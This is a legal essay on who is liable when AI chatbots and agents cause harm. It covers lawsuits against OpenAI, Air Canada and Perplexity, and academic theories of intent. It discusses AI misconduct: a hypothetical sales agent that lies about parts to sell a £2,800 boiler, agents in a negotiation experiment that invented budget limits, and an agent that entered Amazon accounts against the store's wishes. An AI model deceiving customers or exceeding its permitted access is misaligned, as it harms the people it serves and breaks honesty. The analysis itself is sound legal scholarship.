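OpenAI's records of the Medicare breach were hard to find among billions of others. In several lawsuits, the plaintiffs argue that the company knew about the danger because software had already flagged the messages at issue as dangerous.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that the company's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%, but that OpenAI neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. The complaint also alleges that the software gave a risk score of zero to a photograph he sent shortly before he died.

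The 377 flags are automated classifications and do not show that any employee read a message. Tesla's computers similarly recorded George McGee's 23 lockouts from Autopilot, though possibly no one looked at the records. By themselves, the flags support only constructive knowledge, because a reasonable company that had built a detector for suicidal messages would have made it trigger a response after the first hundred flags.

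The number of users is probably OpenAI's best defense, but it does not explain why an account with hundreds of flags would get no special treatment. The company estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week, far too many for staff to read every conversation. A program, however, can easily count the flags on each account.

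The family has a better chance of proving knowledge if it focuses on the managers who decided what should happen after a flag. In October 2025, the Raines amended their complaint to allege intentional misconduct. They claimed that OpenAI had twice weakened its rules on self-harm before Adam's death, including by telling ChatGPT to continue conversations it was previously supposed to refuse. People write and approve such rules, so a court can ask what they knew and why they made the change, as prosecutors did with Practice Fusion's opioid alert. Those people could have made the change without wanting or expecting harm, since ending a conversation abruptly can leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to.

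OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025, denying that ChatGPT had caused the death and saying that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT and had broken the terms of use. The messages directing him to seek help are evidence that a safeguard was working, but also that the software had repeatedly detected a risk, so they may hurt OpenAI's case as Tesla's account of its precautions hurt Tesla's.

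### Human review before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June, after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some had wanted to alert Canadian police, but that the company's leaders decided against it. Victims' families sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March and in California in April.

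The evidence of knowledge is quite different from that in *Raine*:

| | *Raine* | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic flag | 377 flagged messages, according to the complaint | Systems flagged the account, as OpenAI has confirmed |
| Human review | The number of flags does not show any | About a dozen employees discussed the account, according to press reports |
| Managers' decision | General rules on conversations about self-harm, allegedly weakened | A ban, but no call to the police |

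If the press reports are right, people at OpenAI had discussed the account together, and under the broad American rule their knowledge is the company's. The families then don't need to argue that a flag counts as knowledge, or to combine what separate employees knew.

What OpenAI knew is still disputed. The suit in British Columbia alleges that the company knew specifically that the attacker was planning a mass killing. OpenAI said that it had seen no credible and imminent plan, which was its threshold for contacting the police. Someone can know that a user has written violent scenarios without knowing that the user will act on them, and many people who write such things never do. The employees' reported alarm is better evidence of recklessness than of knowledge, because it suggests that the company considered the risk and chose not to act. But the managers might have weighed the same risk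 honestly and reached a different view. It would be odd to treat one employee's prediction as a fact the company knew when other employees had considered and rejected it.

OpenAI later loosened its reporting threshold and said it would report the same account under the new rules. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April 2026 for not alerting the police. The new threshold and the apology both look like admissions, but American courts generally do not allow a later improvement as proof of earlier fault, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make changes.

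Knowledge alone would not make OpenAI liable. People usually have no legal duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. California's Supreme Court made an exception for psychotherapists in *Tarasoff* (1976), where a patient had told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman and later did. The families need a court to recognise a comparable duty for a company with millions of users it has never met.

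### Whose statement a chatbot's output is

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about fares for travelling to his grandmother's funeral. It told him that he could book at the normal price and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. But the airline's policy, stated on another page of its website, was not to give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

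In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the website, so its statements were Air Canada's, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so he had to show that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate, but not that anyone at the airline knew what it had told him. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning seems hard to dispute where a company puts a chatbot on its own website to answer customers' questions.

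When the law requires knowledge that a statement is false, the company has a much stronger defence. In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. It produced a false summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host unconnected to the case, was accused of embezzlement. Riehl soon found that this was false and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). As a public figure, Walters had to prove that the company knew ChatGPT's statement about him was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. No one at OpenAI had written the statement or seen it before Riehl, the user who received it. Walters argued that the company knew ChatGPT sometimes invents things, but the judge did not accept this general knowledge as knowledge that the statement about him was false. She found that he had not proved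 even negligence. She also held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because of OpenAI's warnings, and that Walters had suffered no damages.

The general knowledge in *Walters* resembles a carmaker's knowledge that some of its cars will crash. The case would be different if someone had complained about a particular falsehood and the chatbot kept repeating it. In 2025, the activist Robby Starbuck alleged that Meta's chatbot still linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol months after he had told the company that this was false. Meta settled, so no court decided whether his complaint gave the company the necessary knowledge. Under ordinary legal principles, it probably would have, at least once an employee had read the complaint.

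### Chatbots as products

Plaintiffs can avoid much of this difficulty if the law treats a chatbot as a product, because a defective-product claim does not require proof of what the maker knew. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother in Florida sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to a chatbot character. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed the product liability claims to continue where they concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than the ideas or expressions in the conversations. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

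The distinction between design and expression may be hard to apply, since a chatbot's design determines what it tends to say. If a company trained a chatbot to discourage users from leaving, a plaintiff would call the resulting messages a design defect, and the company would call them expression.

The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided Character Technologies, which would have required the mother to prove actual knowledge. The ruling let her try to prove that the app was defective, but did not decide whether it was. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could consider either claim.

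### An agent that shops for its user

When an agent acts for a user, its actions might count as the user's or as those of the company that runs it. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose agent can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, and sued it in November 2025 under federal and California computer fraud laws. Perplexity argued that an assistant working on a user's instructions has the same permissions as the user.

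In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered users' Amazon accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction later that month while it considered Perplexity's challenge. The injunction was granted because Amazon seemed likely to win, so it is not a final finding that Perplexity broke the law.

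The federal statute covers intentional access without authorisation, but Amazon did not have to show what the agent intended or understood. Amazon had told Perplexity directly that it did not want the agent in its store, and Perplexity had kept offering the service. Such evidence seems to be missing in the Medicare case, where OpenAI had asked for spending figures and its staff apparently learned only weeks later how the agent had tried to get them. An operator could more easily deny intent if its agent had chosen the store on its own and nobody at the company had heard of the owner's objection.

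## Rules and theories for attributing an AI agent's conduct

The law has most difficulty when an AI agent does wrong on its own initiative and nobody at the company knows about it. Suppose a heating company uses an AI agent to sell boilers on its website, with instructions to increase sales and answer customers' questions. Dana asks whether her old boiler is worth repairing. The agent finds the part she needs in stock for £150, but tells her that the manufacturer has stopped making parts for that model, and she buys a new boiler for £2,800. No employee reads the conversation.

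If a human salesman had made this false statement knowing the part was in stock, he would have committed fraud, and his employer would normally be liable even if no manager knew what he had said. The agent had the same information, but it is not a legal person and cannot commit fraud, so no one in the case seems to have had the guilty mind that fraud requires.

Most answers also depend on whether the company was careful, careless or complicit. Suppose the careful company tested the agent on thousands of practice conversations, found no lies like this one, and regularly checks real conversations. The careless company did no testing. At the complicit company, a manager read several complaints about invented shortages, saw that sales were up, and left the agent running.

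### Objective standards for agents without intentions

Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do. Companies might therefore escape liability that depends on intention by using software in place of staff. Ayres and Balkin propose that courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Alternatively, where a rule would require knowledge or recklessness from a human, courts could require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and deploy the program.

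Ayres and Balkin explain why the law sometimes requires proof of what someone was thinking. In 2023, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors in an online threats case must show that the defendant had some awareness that his messages could be threatening, because people unsure whether their speech was legal might otherwise censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin argue that this concern does not apply to software, which has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence.

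A developer that had to pay for every careless falsehood might stop its chatbot from discussing public figures at all, and users would then lose true information too. Ayres and Balkin answer that the law does not protect a deliberate defamer just because listeners want to hear him. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a deliberate defamer is already liable under the existing rule, and the dispute is about whether to relax that rule for software. The objection matters much less for the boiler agent, since customers gain nothing from hearing about invented shortages.

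More seriously, the two remedies can give different results. If a court presumes that the agent intended Dana to believe it and treats it like the human salesman, even the careful company is liable. This fits Ayres and Balkin's principle that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent" for a human. But if the court requires only reasonable care, the careful company is not liable and Dana bears the loss.

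Their examples mostly apply a standard of reasonable care. When a language model falsely accuses someone of invented crimes, they compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a dishonest journalist. Its designers would have to choose training data carefully, filter harmful output, test the model and keep updating it. Warnings would not excuse poor design. Under that approach, the careless company would probably have to compensate Dana, and the developer might too if it had skipped similar precautions.

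Treating fraud as carelessness could also cost some victims money. CMS's *LLM let you down*, which discusses claims against sellers of AI software, points out that contracts cannot exclude liability for fraud. But they can often limit liability for carelessness. Ayres and Balkin could reply that a limited claim is better than a fraud claim that fails because no human knew about the lie.

### Intent as a legal tool

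Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as their example of "metaphysical denial", the view that machines lack minds and so cannot have intentions. This is a little unfair, because Ayres and Balkin would let courts ascribe intentions to programs, as Gervais and Nay acknowledge elsewhere. The two pairs differ more over what a court should examine. Ayres and Balkin focus on how carefully people built and used the system, while Gervais and Nay would also examine what the system did.

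They list five factors that can justify treating an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Applied to the boiler agent, they might come out like this:

| Factor | Boiler agent |
|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | It chose the lie itself, with instructions only to sell and answer questions |
| Goal persistence | Stronger if it tried other arguments first and lied when Dana hesitated |
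| Inducement of reliance | The company presents it as an expert on heating |
| Opacity | Nobody can fully explain why it contradicted the stock record |
| Deployment context | Less sensitive than medicine, but more so if Dana is frail and has no heating |

Most of the factors favour attributing the lie to the company as intentional. Gervais and Nay would add that agency law generally holds a principal liable for false statements an agent makes within its authority, and that a broader mandate puts more of the risk on the principal. In their negotiation experiment, agents invented budget limits without being told to, and they call such deception a predictable by-product of giving an agent a goal and the freedom to pursue it. So even the careful company would probably be liable.

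This raises the worry that companies will have to answer for what they could not foresee. Gervais and Nay reply that human agents also surprise the people they work for, and that unpredictability has never been a complete defence in agency law. The company chose to delegate and usually understands its system better than the customer does. Their reply is persuasive for the £2,800, which the company received because of the lie. It would be less persuasive if Dana's purchase had led to £2 million of losses that no testing could have predicted.

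Another objection, a technical one, is that a court adopting the theory would be extending agency law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* of agency law, published in 2006, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent. And a principal is normally liable for an agent's fraud because the agent committed fraud. Gervais and Nay accept that existing doctrines need some modification, but this would be a bigger change than their comparison with ordinary employees implies.

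They also respond to critics who think their approach would turn AI systems into legal persons under another name. A court might attribute an agent's conduct to a company for a contract claim but not for a criminal charge, whereas a legal person has rights and duties across all areas of law. The agent would gain no right to own property or sue, and the company would still have to pay. They compare this with the law on animals, which can make a dog's owner pay for a bite without deciding whether the dog had a guilty mind.

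The list of factors is less convincing as a test for deception. If the agent had misread the stock database, the company would still have presented it as an expert, and the agent's error might be just as hard to explain. Only the first two factors help much in judging purpose. The other three are better reasons for making the company pay than for finding that anyone was deceived on purpose.

In criminal cases, Gervais and Nay would ask whether humans deployed the agent while consciously disregarding a serious risk, and would not use the agent's intent to convict anyone. They also suggest that failing to stress-test a system in a high-risk setting could support a finding of wilful blindness. But under the US Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech*, the careless company's failure to test would not be enough. Someone there would have to believe that the agent was very probably lying and take deliberate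 steps to avoid finding out.

### The system's behaviour as evidence of human fault

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, use an agent's behaviour to work out what people did wrong. They call their approach a "permeable" legal fiction, meaning that a court examines the humans behind the machine. Corporate personhood, by contrast, can shield the people inside a company.

One proposed method treats an AI agent's goal-directedness as evidence of human intent, because people choose its training rewards and instructions. It treats the agent's ability to predict outcomes as evidence of what those people could have foreseen, and its safety design as evidence of how much care they took. A court would then draw a graph connecting the people, companies and AI systems involved, to trace how each contributed to the harm.

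For the boiler agent, the graph would run from the model's developer through the heating company to Dana. The developer would bear more of the fault if it had trained the model with rewards for closing sales but not for accuracy. If the heating company had turned off a feature that checked claims against the stock list, more of the fault would fall on the company. A log entry that rated the statement "probably false" would help show that the lie was foreseeable.

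The evidence of intent is the weakest part. Mukherjee and Chang describe an AI's goal as its creators' "encoded, operational will", but a trained system may pursue something other than what its training rewarded. The CoinRun player, for example, learned to run to the right although its developers had rewarded it for collecting coins. The boiler agent's instructions show that the company wanted sales, as nearly every company does. Mukherjee and Chang partly allow for this, since they think a goal such as maximising user engagement "at all costs" might show recklessness or negligence instead of specific intent.

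The argument for inferring intent also rests partly on the Bank of New England case, in which the court pooled employees' knowledge to determine what the bank knew. Courts have generally not extended that reasoning to purpose, and a machine's records are even less directly connected to anyone's purpose than employees' knowledge is.

Mukherjee and Chang's argument about foreseeability is stronger, because they claim only constructive knowledge. A drug company can't call a side effect unforeseeable if its own trials predicted it, and they would treat an AI system's warnings the same way. But they also include "embedded knowledge", the information a model absorbs in training. A model trained on much of the internet has processed descriptions of almost every kind of fraud. If that made every fraud foreseeable, the word would mean very little. They leave courts to work out the limits.

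A court might still find that the careful company and the developer did nothing wrong. Mukherjee and Chang want to close what they call an "accountability chasm", but better evidence can only reveal fault that exists. Critics might object that nobody is then culpable for a lie that a human salesman could have gone to prison for. Someone could still owe Dana her money back, because English and American courts can already let a buyer cancel a contract over an important false statement, even if the seller made it innocently.

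### Intent in a company's systems

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, looks for intent in the company itself, using a model she calls "systems intentionality". Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, argues that companies "manifest" their states of mind through their systems of conduct, policies and practices. In her view, these systems both reveal the company's intention and constitute it. Under this model, a court does not have to find a manager who privately had the intention.

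The model received support in the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners, trading as Captain Cook College, sold online vocational courses that students could pay for with government loans. In 2015, as its profits fell, the college dropped two safeguards: a follow-up call to new students and the practice of withdrawing inactive students before they owed fees. Enrolments rose, and many people incurred debts for courses they barely used. The consumer regulator sued, and the High Court upheld the finding that the college had acted unconscionably.

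Justice Gordon wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems. Justice Edelman preferred the term "systems liability" and reasoned that a court can establish a company's state of mind without attributing an individual's to it. Both found that the college had acted knowingly and intentionally. Bant argues that two of the other five judges may have endorsed Gordon's analysis, but she accepts that the court's support was partial and limited to the issues in the case. *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, published in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, goes further by attributing the idea to the High Court as a whole and extending its implications to wrongdoing through AI, which was not an issue in the case.

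In *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, Bant also applies the model, as a thought experiment, to an automated system, the Australian government's "Robodebt" scheme. From 2015, the scheme used averaged income data to demand repayments from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Ministers and senior officials claimed ignorance or error. Bant finds a culpable organisational mindset that goes well beyond those individual failings.

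Under the model, a court could readily infer that deception was part of how the complicit boiler company did business, because the company had a sales target, had evidence that the agent was lying to meet it, and routinely ignored complaints. The careful company's systems support the opposite inference, since it tested for lies and kept checking.

Intent is harder to attribute to the careless company, which adopted a sales target and an untested agent but did not knowingly adopt the agent's lie. Even if the agent had lied to one customer in five for a year, it would seem wrong to say the company intended the lies if nobody had noticed them. Companies also run systems that nobody designed as a whole. Knight Capital lost $460 million when forgotten code bought and sold millions of shares, and it would be absurd to conclude that Knight intended the loss.

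Bant could reply that a court would read Knight's conduct in context, and that no business plans to ruin itself. The inference of intention is much stronger when a system benefits the company, and stronger still when the company has removed a safeguard to increase the benefit, as Captain Cook College did. But on the broader reading of the judgment in Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*, it doesn't matter whether a company intended a risk to materialise if its system foreseeably created that risk. If that reading is right, the test is close to Ayres and Balkin's reasonable care, and calling the result intention makes the company sound worse than the evidence shows.

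### How far the theories disagree

The following table gives the likely result for each company. It involves some guesswork, since none of these scholars has written about Dana's boiler.

| | Careful company | Careless company | Complicit company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayres and Balkin | Liable only if the court ascribes intent to the agent | Liable for lack of reasonable care | Liable |
| Gervais and Nay | Liable, because the lie was within the agent's task | Liable | Liable; managers may also be criminally reckless |
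| Mukherjee and Chang | Probably not at fault | Negligent, with constructive knowledge | Reckless or worse |
| Bant | No culpable intention | Perhaps indifference | Deception was part of its system |

The theories are least useful for the complicit company, because a manager knew what was happening and existing fraud law could probably cover it. They differ most on the careful company, where the practical question is who should bear the losses from a lie that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

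### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

No English court has decided a case like Dana's. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement of July 2026 describes how its members expect existing law to apply when AI causes harm that nobody set out to cause. The statement does not bind judges, but courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* by Whittaker, one of the experts who advised on the new statement.

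The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", as quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). This passage concerns causation, and someone suing in negligence must also show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it.

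Another person's free decision can break the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. A knife manufacturer, for example, is not normally liable for a stabbing, because the attacker chose to do it. An AI agent's autonomous choice looks similar to the attacker's, but if it broke the causal link, there might be nobody to hold responsible. The Taskforce therefore expects courts to hold developers and deployers liable for foreseeable kinds of autonomous act.

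Much will depend on how broadly courts describe the "kind" of act. Even if nobody foresaw a lie about boiler parts, lying to customers to win sales is a foreseeable kind of behaviour for an agent with a sales target. The Singapore judges in *Quoine* similarly required a programmer to foresee only the type of mistake. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), the Taskforce considers the system's capabilities, limitations and autonomy relevant, as well as the supervision that people gave it or should have given it.

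Law firms have drawn different lessons about how autonomy affects liability. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that a developer is more likely to be liable the more a system can do without humans, while A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes the Taskforce's concession that courts may struggle to impose liability at higher levels of autonomy unless the law develops. Both can be right, because courts may expect more precautions from the developer of a very autonomous agent, but such an agent is also more likely to do something nobody could have foreseen.

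The Taskforce rejects vicarious liability for the AI agent's conduct, which would be the most direct way of treating the agent like a salesman. Slaughter and May explain that an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses AI, but not for the AI itself, because it is not a person. Gervais and Nay's comparison with employees therefore has little support in English law. Dana would have to show that the company itself was careless in how it chose, tested or supervised the agent.

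Someone who is given a false statement by a company's chatbot could probably treat it as the company's own. The Taskforce expects courts to do so when a business presents a chatbot as speaking for it, although Enyo Law notes that no English authority has decided whether an AI can make a statement "on behalf" of someone. The developer of the underlying model is less likely to be treated as the maker of the statement.

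In the Taskforce's view, deceit still requires human knowledge or recklessness, and an intention that someone will act on the statement. A&O Shearman explain that no one needs to have reviewed the particular statement, as long as humans were sufficiently involved in setting the communication's parameters or objectives, or in deploying it.

Under that test, the careful company did not deceive Dana, and the complicit company very likely did. It is unclear whether the careless company did. Its managers wanted customers to believe the agent, but their failure to test it does not necessarily mean they didn't care whether its statements were true. An instruction such as "say whatever closes the sale" would be much better evidence of recklessness.

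The Misrepresentation Act 1967 may help business customers more. Under the Act, a party whose false statement leads someone into a contract may have to pay damages unless it proves that it reasonably believed the statement. If Dana had bought the boiler for a guest house, the company would have to prove that it reasonably believed a sentence none of its staff had read. It might argue that it reasonably believed the agent was accurate in general, but that might not be enough. Consumers have separate rights against misleading sales practices.

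According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce suggests that courts could draw inferences in a claimant's favour, or treat the claimant's evidence more generously, when the defendant failed to keep relevant information.

### The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. Like the *Model Penal Code*, it has no legal force until a legislature enacts it. It covers systems that can act without a human reviewing or intervening in each action, whether or not they are deterministic.

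Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. A court cannot refuse to attribute an action solely because the outcome was unexpected. The heating company would therefore be bound by the sale to Dana without any evidence of what it knew or intended. A company would also be bound if its agent had sold her a boiler at a price its managers disliked.

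Knowledge is also relevant under a provision on unexpected actions, which states can leave out. Suppose the agent sells Dana the £2,800 boiler for £2.80. She could not rely on the sale if the company could not reasonably have expected the agent to do this and she knew or should have known that the company did not expect it. This test is closer to Lord Mance's dissent in *Quoine* than to the majority's programmer test, because a court would not have to examine anyone's reasons for writing the code.

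The optional provision would not help Dana with the agent's lie, since it protects the party whose system behaved unexpectedly. The model law determines whose act the agent's message was, but whether a false message amounts to fraud is a matter of national law. In a country where fraud requires a guilty mind, Dana would still have to find one.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 bars civil defendants from arguing as a defence that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to defendants who developed, modified or used the AI system alleged to have caused the harm.

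The heating company therefore could not avoid liability in California by arguing that its agent had decided to lie without instructions. Air Canada made a similar argument when it denied liability for what its chatbot had told Jake Moffatt.

But AB 316 removes a defence without creating a new claim. Dana would still have to prove every element of her claim, whether for fraud, negligence or something else. If she alleged fraud, she would have to prove knowledge or recklessness, and the company could reply that nobody there knew about the lie. It would then be denying an element of her claim, not blaming the agent.

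The law also lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. The careful company could therefore argue that thousands of tests gave it no reason to expect such a lie. Its lawyers would have to phrase this carefully, because saying that the company could not have foreseen what the agent would do is close to saying that the agent did it by itself. Courts will have to decide how much of that old defence companies can still use as an argument about foreseeability.

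AB 316 may have its largest effect when several companies are involved. Without it, the developer and the heating company could both blame the agent's autonomy. The law still lets them blame each other, but neither can assign part of the fault to the software. It also doesn't prevent jurors from shifting the AI's share of the blame to the victim or the user, as some participants did in the mock-juror experiment by Nguyen and colleagues when they could no longer blame the AI.

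### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes furthest in making knowledge irrelevant. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under rules from 1985.

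Under the EU's product liability directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove that the maker knew of the defect, intended harm or was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take account of its ability to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The EU has therefore largely accepted that companies may have to pay for harm they did not foresee.

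Proof may also be easier than in the cases against Tesla or UnitedHealth. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to comply. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the claimant need only show that this was likely, and the court must then presume it. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

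However, Dana could not use the directive to recover her £2,800. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to some property and loss of non-professional data, but not financial loss alone. The European Commission had also proposed rules to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but decided in 2025 to withdraw them. Her claim would depend on ordinary national law, where knowledge or intent may matter again.

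Suppose instead that the agent tells Dana her old boiler is safe, despite sensor readings that indicate a carbon monoxide leak, and she is poisoned. The directive covers this kind of injury, but the developer might object that her claim concerns information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's highest court held that printing harmful advice about treating pain with grated horseradish did not make a newspaper a defective product. Dana would reply that the agent is software that malfunctioned. American courts have similar difficulty separating a chatbot's design from what it expresses.

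Knowledge still matters only as a defence. Unless a country has opted out, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Proving that its own staff did not know about the defect is not enough. A developer would have trouble using this defence for an agent that lies to meet its target, because researchers have already published examples of agents doing that.
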